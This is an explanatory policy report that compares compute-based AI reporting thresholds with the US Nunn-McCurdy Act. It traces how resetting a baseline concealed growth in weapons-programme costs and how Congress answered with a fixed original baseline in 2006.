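# Reporting thresholds for growth in AI training compute and cost, and how resetting the baseline defeats them

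## What is a growth-based reporting threshold?

A growth-based reporting threshold requires someone to file a report once a measured quantity has risen by a set percentage or multiple above a previously recorded figure, called the baseline. Such a requirement is also called a growth trigger. The best-known example is the US Nunn-McCurdy Act, which requires the Department of Defense to tell Congress when the cost of a major weapons programme rises too far above its baseline. Laws on artificial intelligence mostly use absolute thresholds instead, imposing duties on developers whose models exceed a fixed amount of computing. No AI bill or law seems to use the Nunn-McCurdy design yet.

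### Training compute and training cost

The AI models in this report are very large sets of numbers called parameters. To train a model, a computer repeatedly runs data through it and adjusts the parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

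A FLOP total measures an amount of computation, and is easily confused with the speeds that chip makers quote in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second and so performs about 1.9×10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, ten thousand such chips would take about a year to perform 10^26 FLOP, the figure that appears most often in American rules. In practice they would take longer, since chips rarely reach their rated speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the largest training run on public record, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP.

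Training cost is the money spent on training. For the main training run, it is largely the price of chip time, so it rises in step with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million. They assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, which they call rather optimistic, and left out staff and all computing outside the main run. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about a fifth of 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $14 million at their rate, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developing it cost "much more" than $100 million. Presumably, part of the gap comes from older, more expensive chips and part from the omitted work before and around the final run.

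Compute and cost also grow at different speeds. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. For the largest language models since 2020, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts annual growth at fivefold for compute but only 3.5-fold for cost, since a dollar buys more computing each year. A developer's costs will therefore grow more slowly than its compute, and a rule that set the same percentage for both would be stricter on compute.

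### Why governments want notice before release

Compute is an early hint of what a model will be able to do. Researchers have found that a model's errors fall predictably as its training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Practical abilities improve less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic until about 2×10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. Because of this unevenness, Heim and Koessler think it is most important for rules to cover models larger than any yet built, whose dangerous abilities are the hardest to predict. They also call compute a very crude proxy for risk, useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look but not much more. That may be enough for a reporting rule. Developers can also estimate compute early, from the model's design and the amount of data, and they have to do so anyway before committing the money.

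Intervening after a model has been released is disruptive for everyone. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to the model after researchers at Amazon reported a way round its safeguards, and every customer worldwide lost access for 19 days, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). Earlier notice might not have revealed the flaw, but it would have given officials a chance to examine the model before customers depended on it. A presidential order of 2 June already allowed developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic asked Congress that same month to go further by requiring independent tests of models above 10^25 FLOP and creating a legal power to block or delay dangerous ones. An agency can do little with such a power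 if it first learns of a model on launch day.

AI models can also pose risks before they are released. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, said in December 2026 that the leading companies' internal models are sometimes weeks or a couple of months ahead of those the public knows about, and may be the most dangerous because they are the most capable. He wants risk assessment to cover models from the start of training, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026).

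Without a duty to report, outsiders can only guess how much compute leading models use. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, criticised a proposed limit of 10^25 FLOP as about a hundred times below the level of leading models, which implies roughly 10^27 for those models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Four days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them far less (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, 2026). Both men may be right if other companies' models used much more compute, but nobody outside those companies can check, because they treat the numbers as trade secrets. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), concedes in *Measuring model capabilities for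 pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share data on the progress of their training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they publish, among other things, how they divide their compute between uses. McCandlish also said that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, which complicates any rule based on compute.

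### A fixed threshold and a growth trigger compared

A hypothetical developer trains three models in turn, using 2×10^25, 3×10^25 and 2×10^26 FLOP. A fixed threshold is an absolute limit, commonly 10^25 FLOP (in the European Union's AI Act) or 10^26 FLOP (in American rules). For the growth trigger, the baseline in this example is the developer's previous run, and the two settings compared are a low one of 25 per cent and a high one of 100 per cent (a doubling).

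| Run | Growth over previous run | Fixed limit, 10^26 | Fixed limit, 10^25 | Growth trigger, 25% | Growth trigger, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10^25 | none (first run) | no report | report | no report; becomes the baseline | no report; becomes the baseline |
| 3×10^25 | 50% | no report | report | report | no report |
| 2×10^26 | 567% | report | report | report | report |

All four rules produce a report on the third run, but the reports contain different information. Under the 10^26 limit, the regulator learns that a large model exists but has nothing to compare it with. Under a growth trigger, the regulator learns that the developer has just multiplied its compute nearly sevenfold. If a fourth run were the same size as the third, both fixed limits would produce another report, but neither growth trigger would. Growth triggers are therefore sensible if the purpose is to hear about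 change, but they would be a mistake if the regulator needs to know about every powerful model.

Growth triggers have two problems of their own. A developer whose first model takes 10^27 FLOP has no baseline and so nothing to report, even though its model would be larger than any in the table. Fixing this requires either a fixed limit alongside the trigger or an assigned baseline for newcomers. A university group that moves from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP has grown tenfold, so it would have to report a model too small to cause concern. This is easy to fix with a minimum size below which the trigger does not apply. The Nunn-McCurdy Act likewise covers only the most expensive programmes.

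Measured growth also depends on which earlier run is the baseline, a choice the table does not make explicit. The third run is 567 per cent larger than the second and 900 per cent larger than the first. Both figures are far above any plausible trigger, so the choice makes no difference here, but with smaller steps it can determine whether a report is required.

### The parts of a growth trigger

A growth trigger needs a measured quantity, a baseline, a percentage or multiple, a measurement date, a recipient and a consequence before it can operate.

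The quantity might be FLOP or dollars, and the drafters must decide which work counts towards it. The baseline might be the developer's last model, its first model, or its own plan for the current one. The percentage sets how much growth is considered ordinary. The date of comparison could be when the developer approves the plan, when training starts or when training ends, but only the first two give a government notice before the model exists. The recipient must be able to understand the report and act on it. For weapons, the recipient is Congress; for AI, it would more likely be a specialist agency. The consequence can range from a written explanation to a halt to the project.

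*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes a suggestion, which it labels speculative, that comes close to a growth trigger for AI. It suggests that agencies could treat a change in training compute as one sign that a regulated product has changed enough to need a fresh review. Its example is software in medical devices, under the US Food and Drug Administration. The suggestion includes a quantity (training compute), an implied baseline (the version the agency has already reviewed), a recipient (the agency) and a consequence (a new submission before sale). It lacks a percentage and a date of measurement, so a manufacturer could not tell whether a 30 per cent increase calls for a submission, or when to calculate the increase.

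### Overrun and scale-up

"Growth" can mean either an overrun or a scale-up, and a rule written for one cannot replace a rule written for the other. An overrun is growth beyond a project's own estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) uses the term for a programme that surpasses its initial cost estimate. A scale-up is growth from one model to the next. If the invented developer planned its third run at 2×10^26 FLOP and used exactly that, its overrun would be zero and its scale-up 567 per cent. If it then planned a small model at 10^25 FLOP and needed 1.5×10^25, its overrun would be 50 per cent, even though the model was smaller than any of the earlier three.

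Defence law measures how far a weapon's cost overruns the agreed price, because the worry is that the price was wrong. With AI, most of the concern is about scale-up, since a model trained with far more compute than its predecessors may have abilities that nobody has tested for, even if the developer kept to its budget. An overrun rule copied into AI law would not require a report on a hundredfold increase in compute that went to plan. The rule could still have a smaller use if developers had to give notice of their planned compute, because having to report any large excess over the plan would discourage them from filing low estimates.

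The Nunn-McCurdy Act's percentages do not carry over to AI training compute either. The smallest increase that counts as a breach under the Act is 15 per cent. At Epoch AI's fivefold annual rate, the compute used to train the largest language models grows by that much in about a month. A 15 per cent trigger would therefore catch nearly every new flagship model on the trend line. A trigger meant to catch only unusual jumps would have to be set at a multiple of the baseline, probably several times its level.

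That trend describes the industry's largest models, and a single developer may depart from it. In March 2025, Willison (2025) reproduced a note in which Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger. According to McCandlish, most Claude models of 2026 were still below 10^26 FLOP. Training compute may have grown severalfold since Claude 3.7 Sonnet or hardly at all. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP leaves no record of growth below that level, which a growth-based threshold could capture.

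A growth-based threshold can fill the gap only if its baseline stays fixed. Re-baselining replaces the current baseline with a new one, which "resets the measurement of cost growth to zero", according to *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. A developer that re-baselined after every run, and made each run 40 per cent larger than the last, would never reach a 50 per cent threshold, even though its eighth model would take about ten times the compute of its first. Congress had the same problem with weapons programmes, and in 2006 it added a second baseline that mostly stays fixed. Would that also work for the compute and money used to train AI models, and what growth would it still miss?

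## How does US defence law measure cost growth?

The Nunn-McCurdy Act compares the cost of one unit of a weapon, such as one helicopter or one missile, with the unit cost the Department of Defense recorded when it approved the programme. It does not track the programme's total cost, so a programme can breach the Act while that total is falling.

### Origin and coverage

In the early 1980s the Black Hawk helicopter, the Patriot missile and other prominent weapons ran far over their cost estimates. On 14 May 1981 Senator Sam Nunn proposed an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill that would require the Defense Department to tell Congress about large cost increases. President Reagan signed the Nunn-McCurdy Act, sponsored by Nunn and Representative David McCurdy, in September 1982. McCurdy expected the law to work mainly by embarrassing senior Pentagon officials. Facing a bad reaction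 from the White House budget office, Congress or the public, they would have to ask whether a programme was still worth its new price. Senator John Tower, then chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, was less hopeful about the 1981 amendment and likened it to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016).

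The Act applies only to major defense acquisition programs. Under the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs*, a programme normally qualifies if the department expects to spend more than $1 billion on its research and development or more than $4.5 billion on procurement, in 2024 dollars. The Secretary of Defense can also designate a smaller one. Congress set these limits in December 2025, replacing limits of $300 million and $1.8 billion in 1990 dollars, which the Congressional Research Service converts to $525 million and $3.065 billion in 2020 dollars. Inflation since 2020 explains only part of the increase, so the Act no longer covers programmes between the old and new limits unless the Secretary designates them.

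The U.S. Code's cost-growth rules exclude programmes on the Defense Department's rapid prototyping and rapid fielding pathway, the department's business computer systems, and certain software and hardware that it buys under separate rules, even when these are expensive.

### The two unit costs

The department calculates two figures for a programme that is buying equipment:

Programme acquisition unit cost = (development + procurement + military construction) ÷ number of units

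Procurement unit cost = procurement ÷ number of units to be bought

Development is mostly a fixed cost, because designing and testing a missile costs about the same whether the military buys a thousand or ten thousand. The first formula spreads that cost over every unit, and the second leaves it out. Both formulas cover the whole planned purchase, including money the department has yet to spend, so they are partly forecasts. The 1982 version of the procurement figure covered only a single year's purchases, and Congress extended it to the whole programme in 1994.

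Neither formula includes the cost of running and maintaining a weapon. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts put this at two-thirds or more of a weapon's lifetime cost. A manager could therefore keep the unit cost below the trigger by saving money on the design, and leave the armed forces with a weapon that is expensive to run.

### The thresholds

The percentages are in section 4371 of the U.S. Code, *Cost growth definitions; applicability of reporting requirements; constant base year dollars*. An increase in either unit cost can cause a breach.

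| Growth in unit cost | Significant breach | Critical breach |
|---|---|---|
| Over the current baseline | 15% or more | 25% or more |
| Over the original baseline | 30% or more | 50% or more |

A programme needs to reach only one of the percentages in a column. The original baseline is the cost estimate that the department prepares before full development begins, or when the programme starts if that is later. The U.S. Code lets the department replace it only after growth beyond the critical level. The current baseline is the most recent approved estimate. Until the department revises that estimate, the two baselines are the same, so the 15 and 25 per cent tests determine the result. Congress added the original-baseline tests in 2006.

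All the percentages are calculated in constant base-year dollars, so the department removes inflation before comparing costs. If a missile's unit cost goes from $100,000 to $120,000 while prices in general rise by 10 per cent, the real growth is about 9 per cent, and there is no breach.

### Who reports, and how long it takes

The U.S. Code requires the programme manager, who runs the programme day to day, to report unit costs every quarter. The reports go to the service acquisition executive, who oversees buying for the Army, Navy or Air Force. A manager who has reasonable cause mid-quarter to suspect a significant breach must report it immediately. The executive then decides whether the programme has crossed a threshold. If the head of that military department agrees that it has, the U.S. Code's *Unit Cost Reports* gives him or her 45 days to notify Congress, counted from the end of the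 quarter or, for a mid-quarter report, from the date of that report.

Congress also receives a Selected Acquisition Report, the department's standard account of a programme's cost, schedule and performance. If the breach is critical, the Secretary of Defense then has 60 days to justify keeping the programme. The table shows how late each step can come if a quarterly report reveals the breach.

| Step | Deadline | If the quarter ended on 31 March |
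|---|---|---|
| Manager reports unit costs | 30 days after the quarter | 30 April |
| Military department notifies Congress | 45 days after the quarter | 15 May |
| Congress receives a Selected Acquisition Report | 45 days after the quarter it covers | 14 August, if it covers April to June |
| Secretary of Defense certifies the programme or ends it | 60 days from the previous deadline | 12 October |

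That is 195 days, the same maximum that the Congressional Research Service calculated in 2016. In 1983 the maximum was 97 days. Nearly half of the current 195 days arises because the Selected Acquisition Report may cover either the quarter in which officials confirm the breach or the one before. Choosing the earlier quarter would bring the last deadline forward to mid-July. The maximum rises to 225 days when the report has to follow the President's budget, and it can reach 285 if the count starts when the manager first has good reason to suspect a breach.

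The department defends the slow pace. It told the Congressional Research Service that timing a breach decision is one of the hardest parts of the Act, because a manager's first warning may be premature and senior officials may still be able to cut costs or drop features. That argument is reasonable for a weapon that takes a decade to build, but much weaker for AI, because training compute more than doubles in 195 days at Epoch AI's fivefold annual rate.

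### What a breach sets off

After a significant breach, the department only has to send Congress a report. The U.S. Code's *Breach of significant cost growth threshold or critical cost growth threshold* lists 17 items for the report, including the reasons for the increase, the original and present cost estimates, any change in the number of units, the steps planned to control costs, and the names of the officers responsible. If Congress does not receive the report, the department may not commit development, procurement or construction money to a major contract under the programme until Congress has had the report for 30 days of continuous session. After a critical breach, this freeze also applies if the Secretary's certification is missing.

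A critical breach puts the programme itself in question. The Secretary must find the root cause of the growth and, with the department's Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, work out four things: what the programme will cost if nothing changes, what it would cost with reasonably reduced requirements, roughly what the alternatives would cost, and how much money other programmes would have to give up. The Secretary must then terminate the programme unless he or she certifies to Congress, under the U.S. Code's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold*, that

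- the programme is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability;
- the Director has found the new cost estimates reasonable;
- the programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers are able to control its costs.

The root-cause analysis and supporting documents go to Congress with the certificate.

Even after certification, the U.S. Code's *Breach of critical cost growth threshold* requires the Secretary to restructure the programme to address the root cause of the cost growth, and to withdraw its most recent milestone approval. A milestone is a formal decision to let a programme enter its next phase, such as production. Until the programme gets a new approval, the department cannot sign new contracts, take up options in existing ones or widen their scope, unless the official in charge of milestones finds this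 necessary to avoid waste during the restructuring. Regular reviews follow, and a later report must show which other programmes lost funding.

Most of these consequences date from 2009, when Congress added the presumption of termination, the root-cause analysis and the withdrawal of approval. It was frustrated that programmes with chronic overruns kept going and that nobody explained why. These additions made McCurdy's reporting rule partly a management rule. The presumption of termination is weaker than it sounds, and cancellations remain uncommon. The Secretary who must justify the programme also heads the department that wants the weapon, and Congress does not have to approve the certificate.

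### What the number of units does to the trigger

The department planned to buy 24,000 of the first version of its Small Diameter Bomb. It later revised its estimate of how many it would use and cut the order to 12,600. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the programme acquisition unit cost rose by 17 per cent, and the programme had a significant breach.

The fixed costs caused this. The Congressional Research Service does not give their amount, but the other figures imply it. If *F* stands for all the spending on development and construction, and nothing else changed, then

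*F* ÷ 12,600 + $23,000 = 1.17 × (*F* ÷ 24,000 + $24,000)

which makes *F* about $166 million. The rest follows, with some rounding.

| | Original plan | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs | 24,000 | 12,600 |
| Price of each bomb | $24,000 | $23,000 |
| Fixed cost per bomb | $6,900 | $13,200 |
| Programme acquisition unit cost | $30,900 | $36,200 |
| Total cost | $742 million | $456 million |

On these figures the department reported a breach on a programme whose total cost had fallen by almost two-fifths. The procurement unit cost, which excludes the fixed costs, fell by 4 per cent and showed no breach. A reader who saw both numbers could have guessed that the fixed costs had been spread over a smaller order. If the department had cut the order to about 10,600, the same calculation would have produced a critical breach and made the programme subject to termination.

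Congress partly addressed this problem in its defence authorisation act for 2012, which lets the Secretary leave milestone approval in place after a critical breach if a change in quantity caused the breach. Excluding the effect of that change, the programme's unit cost must have grown by less than 5 per cent over the current baseline and less than 10 per cent over the original one. The change must not have been a response to rising costs, delays or technical problems. Otherwise a failing programme could cut its order and attribute its higher unit cost to the smaller quantity. Under the current text, the Secretary must also find that the costs of the usual steps would exceed their benefits. The root-cause analysis and the presumption of termination still apply.

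The exception does not address the opposite error, in which a larger order masks cost growth. If the department had doubled its order to 48,000 bombs at the original price, fixed costs could have more than tripled, to about $550 million, before the programme acquisition unit cost rose by 15 per cent. The total bill would have more than doubled without a breach. The procurement unit cost would not have revealed the growth either, because it excludes development.

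The manager of the Marine Corps' AH-1Z attack helicopter programme reportedly said that it had cut its planned purchase from 105 helicopters to 58 to avoid a critical breach. A smaller order normally raises the unit cost, as it did for the bomb, so the helicopters cut from the order were presumably more expensive than the rest.

Averaging costs across a programme can also hide growth in its parts. By 2016 the estimated procurement costs of the first two Ford-class aircraft carriers had grown by 22.9 and 24.0 per cent since the 2008 budget, but the larger programme they belonged to had not breached a threshold.

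A rule meant to catch scale-up in AI would have to measure the total cost of each model rather than dollars per FLOP, the obvious equivalent of a unit cost. At the growth rates Epoch AI reports for the largest language models, the cost per FLOP falls by about 30 per cent a year while spending more than triples. A trigger based on cost per FLOP would not detect that increase in spending.

### The law in late 2026

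The Act is now in sections 4371 to 4377 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Congress renumbered the defence acquisition laws effective January 2022, so older reports cite the same rules as sections 2433 and 2433a. The percentages have not changed. As of May 2026, the U.S. Code lists no amendment to section 4371 after 2021.

The Act does not cover highly classified programmes, but since December 2024 a separate law has required the department to issue guidance applying the same percentages to them. Their reports go to the congressional defence committees, and a critical breach leads to the same reassessment.

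President Trump signed the authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The new law changed which programmes the Act covers more than how the Act works. It raised the size limits and added the exclusion for certain software and hardware. It also removed the Secretary's duty to consult the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers, after a critical breach. The Secretary used to certify that no cheaper alternative would meet the "joint military requirement", but now certifies only that none would provide acceptable capability, which leaves more to the Secretary's judgement.

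*H.R. 4372*, a U.S. House bill from July 2025, would go much further. It would give officials 30 days to decide whether a breach has occurred and another 30 to notify Congress. The department would have to track each item separately when a programme buys two or more costing over $500 million each, so averaging could not hide one carrier's overrun. A second critical breach would end a programme, with no chance of certification. None of this was in force in September 2026, when the Code still had the 45-day deadline.

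Congress had not finished the authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 by 17 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*. The Senate committee's draft contains a new growth trigger for suppliers. According to Anastasia Obis's *Senate lawmakers bring back acquisition reforms dropped from final 2026 NDAA*, a contractor would have to notify the department when a price rose more than 25 per cent above either its agreed bid or what the government paid in the previous calendar year. Because the previous year's price goes up with every increase, a contractor that raised its price by 20 per cent a year would never exceed that limit, but it would exceed the limit based on its fixed bid in the second year.

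## How does resetting a baseline hide growth, and how did Congress respond?

The Nunn-McCurdy Act at first had the same weakness as the Senate's draft rule for contractors, because its baseline moved every year. Under the 1982 version, according to the Congressional Research Service, the department normally measured growth from a programme's annual report for the previous fiscal year. In 1994 Congress replaced the annual report with a formal baseline that officials approve at major stages of a programme. This baseline could last several years, but the department could revise it at any time, and the Act compared costs only with the latest version.

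### How a reset hid growth

According to the Department of Defense, Congress changed the rule in 2006 because programmes could avoid a report by re-baselining shortly before their cost growth reached 15 per cent. The department's own procedure made this easy. A baseline usually carries internal cost limits, typically 10 per cent above the approved figures for development, procurement and construction. A manager who expects to exceed one of these limits must immediately tell the official in charge of milestones, and the programme then has 90 days to settle the matter, which it can do by getting a new baseline approved. *The Effect of the Nunn–McCurdy Amendment on Unit-Cost-Growth of Defense Acquisition Projects* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Spiers, 2010) describes the same 90-day procedure in its history of the Act before 2006, and calls the result the rebaselining loophole.

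Suppose a missile has a baseline unit cost of $100,000 and the latest estimate is $112,000. The estimate is over the internal limit but still below the Act's trigger of $115,000. If officials approve $112,000 as the new baseline, measured growth drops from 12 per cent to zero and the trigger rises to $128,800.

Congress might not learn of a reset for months. GAO found that neither the law nor the department's own policy required the department to report one, so a new baseline usually first appeared in the next annual report. Officials approved a new baseline for the DD(X) destroyer on 23 April 2002, and Congress first saw it in April 2003, after passing that year's defence budget.

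GAO reviewed more than 650 of these reports, covering 1996 to 2003. The department had reset the baseline more than once for 49 of the 81 programmes in the 2003 reports, and 14 times since 1992 for the F/A-22 fighter. The table compares the growth in procurement unit cost that the department reported in constant dollars with the growth since the original baseline, which it did not report in that form.

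| Programme | Reported growth since latest baseline | Growth since original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| F/A-22 fighter | −0.3% over 4 months | 72% over 143 months |
| H-1 helicopter upgrades | −1% over 20 months | 102% over 87 months |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | −4% over 87 months | 126% over 254 months |
| V-22 tilt-rotor aircraft | 6% over 20 months | 132% over 212 months |
| Javelin anti-tank missile | 4% over 34 months | 208% over 174 months |

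GAO chose these as examples, so they are probably worse than the average programme. Some of the growth may also have come from smaller orders, which raise unit costs. Even so, a member of Congress who looked up the Javelin would have found an increase of 4 per cent, although the missile's unit cost had tripled.

The reports did include a longer cost history, but it was not adjusted for inflation, which could also mislead. The F/A-18E/F fighter's unit cost appeared to rise only from $94.6 million in the development estimate to $94.9 million. In 2005 dollars, it rose 37 per cent, from $70 million to $96 million. Presumably the development estimate had included more inflation than actually occurred.

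A reset could also hide a sudden increase. The unit cost of Force XXI Battle Command, an Army battlefield computer system, rose by 73 per cent between one annual estimate and the next. The department had approved a new baseline two and a half months before the later estimate, so it reported no growth. That increase should have set off both of the Act's triggers, but since 1995 the department had excluded from its breach calculations any growth that it attributed to a smaller order or a more capable weapon, and each exclusion required a new baseline.

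The unit cost of the Comanche helicopter, for example, rose by 62 per cent in 27 months. The department attributed 44 percentage points of the rise to cutting the order nearly in half, excluded them, and reported a breach of 18 per cent, below the 25 per cent at which the Secretary of Defense would have had to certify the programme. GAO calculated that without such exclusions 19 programmes would have reached 25 per cent between fiscal years 2001 and 2003, instead of 10. GAO (2005) asked Congress to consider whether the exclusions were appropriate, and now lists the matter as implemented.

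The House committee that drafted the 2006 defence bill believed that the department had "improperly avoided reporting requirements" by re-baselining. GAO's evidence shows that resets kept large increases out of the figures Congress used. It does not establish that managers intended to avoid reporting, because a manager who followed the 90-day procedure in good faith would have produced the same figures as one trying to avoid a report.

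### Why programmes need new baselines

The law requires some resets. In the 2020 edition of the U.S. Code, a rule printed next to *Critical cost growth in major defense acquisition programs* requires the Defense Department to prepare a baseline before full development, another before production and a third before full-rate production. By the time a weapon is ready to be built, managers know far more about its cost than anyone did at the start, and they need a target that reflects this.

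The Congressional Research Service lists four occasions on which department policy allowed a new baseline in 2015:

- a milestone review or the start of full-rate production;
- a major restructuring with full funding;
- a breach;
- a change so large that the programme can no longer meet its existing baseline.

A ban on resets would leave managers with targets that everyone knew to be impossible. If a programme is already 60 per cent over its first estimate and its cost rises by another 10 per cent, the overrun goes from 60 to 76 per cent, and someone has to work out how much of it is new. Against an up-to-date baseline, the same increase shows as 10 per cent. With a fixed baseline and a limit of 50 per cent, the programme would also be permanently in breach, so a further increase would not trigger a new alert.

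The department tried to separate honest resets from evasive ones. In July 2007 it adopted a policy against revising a baseline to avoid a breach. Its December 2008 rules allowed a new baseline after an overrun only if the main cause was external and beyond the manager's control, according to GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011). The 2015 list omits that condition, at least in the Congressional Research Service's summary. The department can loosen its own policy without asking Congress, which is a good reason to put at least one baseline in the law.

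### Section 802

The House bill would have gone further than the final law. According to the committee reports reproduced on Wifcon, a website about federal contracting, it would have allowed only one baseline for the Act's purposes, set at Milestone B, the decision that begins full development. The department could have replaced that baseline only after unit cost had risen more than 25 per cent above it, and would have had to tell Congress of any reset within 30 days. The Senate bill had no similar provision.

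The compromise was section 802 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2006, which took effect on 6 January 2006. It kept the current baseline and added the original one, with higher limits of 30 and 50 per cent, so managers could keep using realistic targets while Congress kept a record of the first one. The law defines the original baseline as the programme's first baseline "without adjustment or revision". A later baseline can replace it only if growth has exceeded the critical threshold. When the department revises the first baseline, it must inform the defence committees in its next Selected Acquisition Report and give its reasons. This is slower than the House's 30 days, but the department previously had no duty to give notice.

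In the missile example, officials could still reset the baseline to $112,000 and later to $125,000, which would raise the current-baseline trigger to $143,750, but the original-baseline trigger would stay at $130,000.

The negotiators from the two chambers hoped, plausibly, that section 802 would lead the department to make more realistic initial estimates. A low estimate makes a programme easier to approve, and under the old rule the department could later replace it and restart the count. Section 802 keeps the first estimate in use, so a low one makes a breach more likely. But the section may also encourage the department to inflate its first estimate to leave more room for growth, and it has no test for that.

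Section 802 did not make clear which estimate was the original. A large programme can have a concept baseline at Milestone A, a development baseline at Milestone B and a production baseline at Milestone C. A year later, Congress specified in section 806 of the next authorisation act (reproduced in Wifcon's *Original Baseline Estimate for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*) that the original is normally the development baseline. The Senate Armed Services Committee preferred this estimate because it is closer to the actual cost and the department has it independently reviewed.

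This was probably the right choice, since estimates made at the concept stage are based on very little knowledge. But it means that growth before the baseline is set never counts. If a weapon's expected cost doubles while engineers are still comparing designs, the doubled figure becomes the original baseline.

### The first reports under the new rule

The department published its first reports under the new rule on 7 April 2006. GAO counted 17 breaches in them, up from 7 in the previous year's reports, and 13 of the 17 were of the original baseline. According to the department, 11 programmes that had no breach under the old rule now had significant breaches. The two counts seem to agree. GAO lists two breaches that met both tests, and if both are among the 13, only the new test caught the other 11.

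The increase arose because the department was now comparing programmes' costs, which had risen over many years, with an older figure. It does not mean that programmes were suddenly worse managed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline*, the Joint Strike Fighter was one of 36 programmes over their original baselines, with growth of between 30 and 50 per cent.

The other 25 of those 36 programmes appear to have grown by even more. Gansler and colleagues found that 25 programmes were over 50 per cent above their original baselines and that the department did not treat this growth as a breach. The new test thus produced reports on programmes that had grown by 30 to 50 per cent but none on those that had grown by more.

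### What the law still let through

The 25 programmes did not need certification because of a transition clause in section 802. If a programme's unit cost was more than 50 per cent above its original baseline on the day the law took effect, its current baseline became its original baseline. Without this clause the Secretary of Defense would have had to certify about 25 programmes at once, which may be why Congress included it.

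The clause still requires every later Selected Acquisition Report on such a programme to show the baseline as the department first set it, the one that replaced it in 2006, and any further revision. A careful reader can therefore work out the full growth, but growth over the first baseline no longer triggers anything. The F/A-22 was presumably one of the 25, as its unit cost was already 72 per cent above the original baseline at the end of 2003. If such a programme's current baseline equalled its actual cost, its unit cost could grow by almost another 25 per cent, to about 115 per cent above the first baseline, before it had a critical breach.

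Programmes whose costs kept rising could still breach the older limit, which was measured against the current baseline. In 2001 the unit cost of the Global Hawk drone had grown by 70 per cent, but the department reported no growth and no breach. In April 2006 the unit cost was more than 25 per cent over the current baseline, which was a critical breach even without the new rule.

The transition clause applied only once, but a permanent exception lets the department adopt a new original baseline after a critical breach of either baseline. A programme that has never reset its baseline therefore qualifies after growth of little more than 25 per cent, even though the test against the original baseline is 50 per cent.

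This exception is easier to defend than the old loophole. Before 2006, the department could reset a baseline instead of reporting to Congress. Now it can set a new original baseline only after a critical breach, which it must report and, since 2009, explain with a root-cause analysis. A programme that continues after such a breach also needs a new target.

The Air Force's Sentinel missile is now at this stage. After it had a critical breach in January 2024, a senior Defense Department official withdrew its Milestone B approval and the associated baselines, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026). The programme is estimated to cost at least $141 billion, and the Air Force is preparing for a new Milestone B decision. If officials adopted $141 billion as both baselines and kept the number of missiles the same, the cost could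 rise by another $35 billion, after inflation, before the next critical breach. Congress would, however, know why the new baselines were so high.

### Honest changes of scope

A programme can also breach a fixed baseline because it changed for good reasons. In 2010 the Army reconsidered how many Excalibur artillery shells it needed and cut its order from 30,000 to 6,264. The programme's total cost fell by 36 per cent, to $1.6 billion, but its unit cost rose by nearly 200 per cent and it had a critical breach. *Grey Wolf helicopter cuts lead to cost overrun breach* (Losey, 2024) reports that the Air Force's Grey Wolf programme also had a critical breach in 2024, after a cut in the number of helicopters. With only a current baseline, officials could approve the smaller order as a new plan and measure growth from there. The original baseline prevents this until after a critical breach.

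Supporters of a fixed baseline can reply that a report is not a penalty. This is largely true for significant breaches, because the department only has to explain what happened, and giving a good explanation does it little harm. All 11 programmes reclassified in 2006 had significant breaches.

Explanations that blame a breach on a change of scope need checking. The department's summary for the DDG-1000 destroyer attributed its breach to a cut from 10 ships to 3 and ruled out poor performance. The root-cause analysis found that the programme had also been trying to incorporate 10 new technologies, 4 of which were immature when it began. Managers of the Apache Block III helicopter mainly blamed their breach on the addition of 56 newly built aircraft, which cost more than upgrading old ones. The root-cause analysis cited independent estimates that the programme would have had a critical breach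 even without the new aircraft. If the law had exempted every programme that reported a change of scope, it would not have required either analysis.

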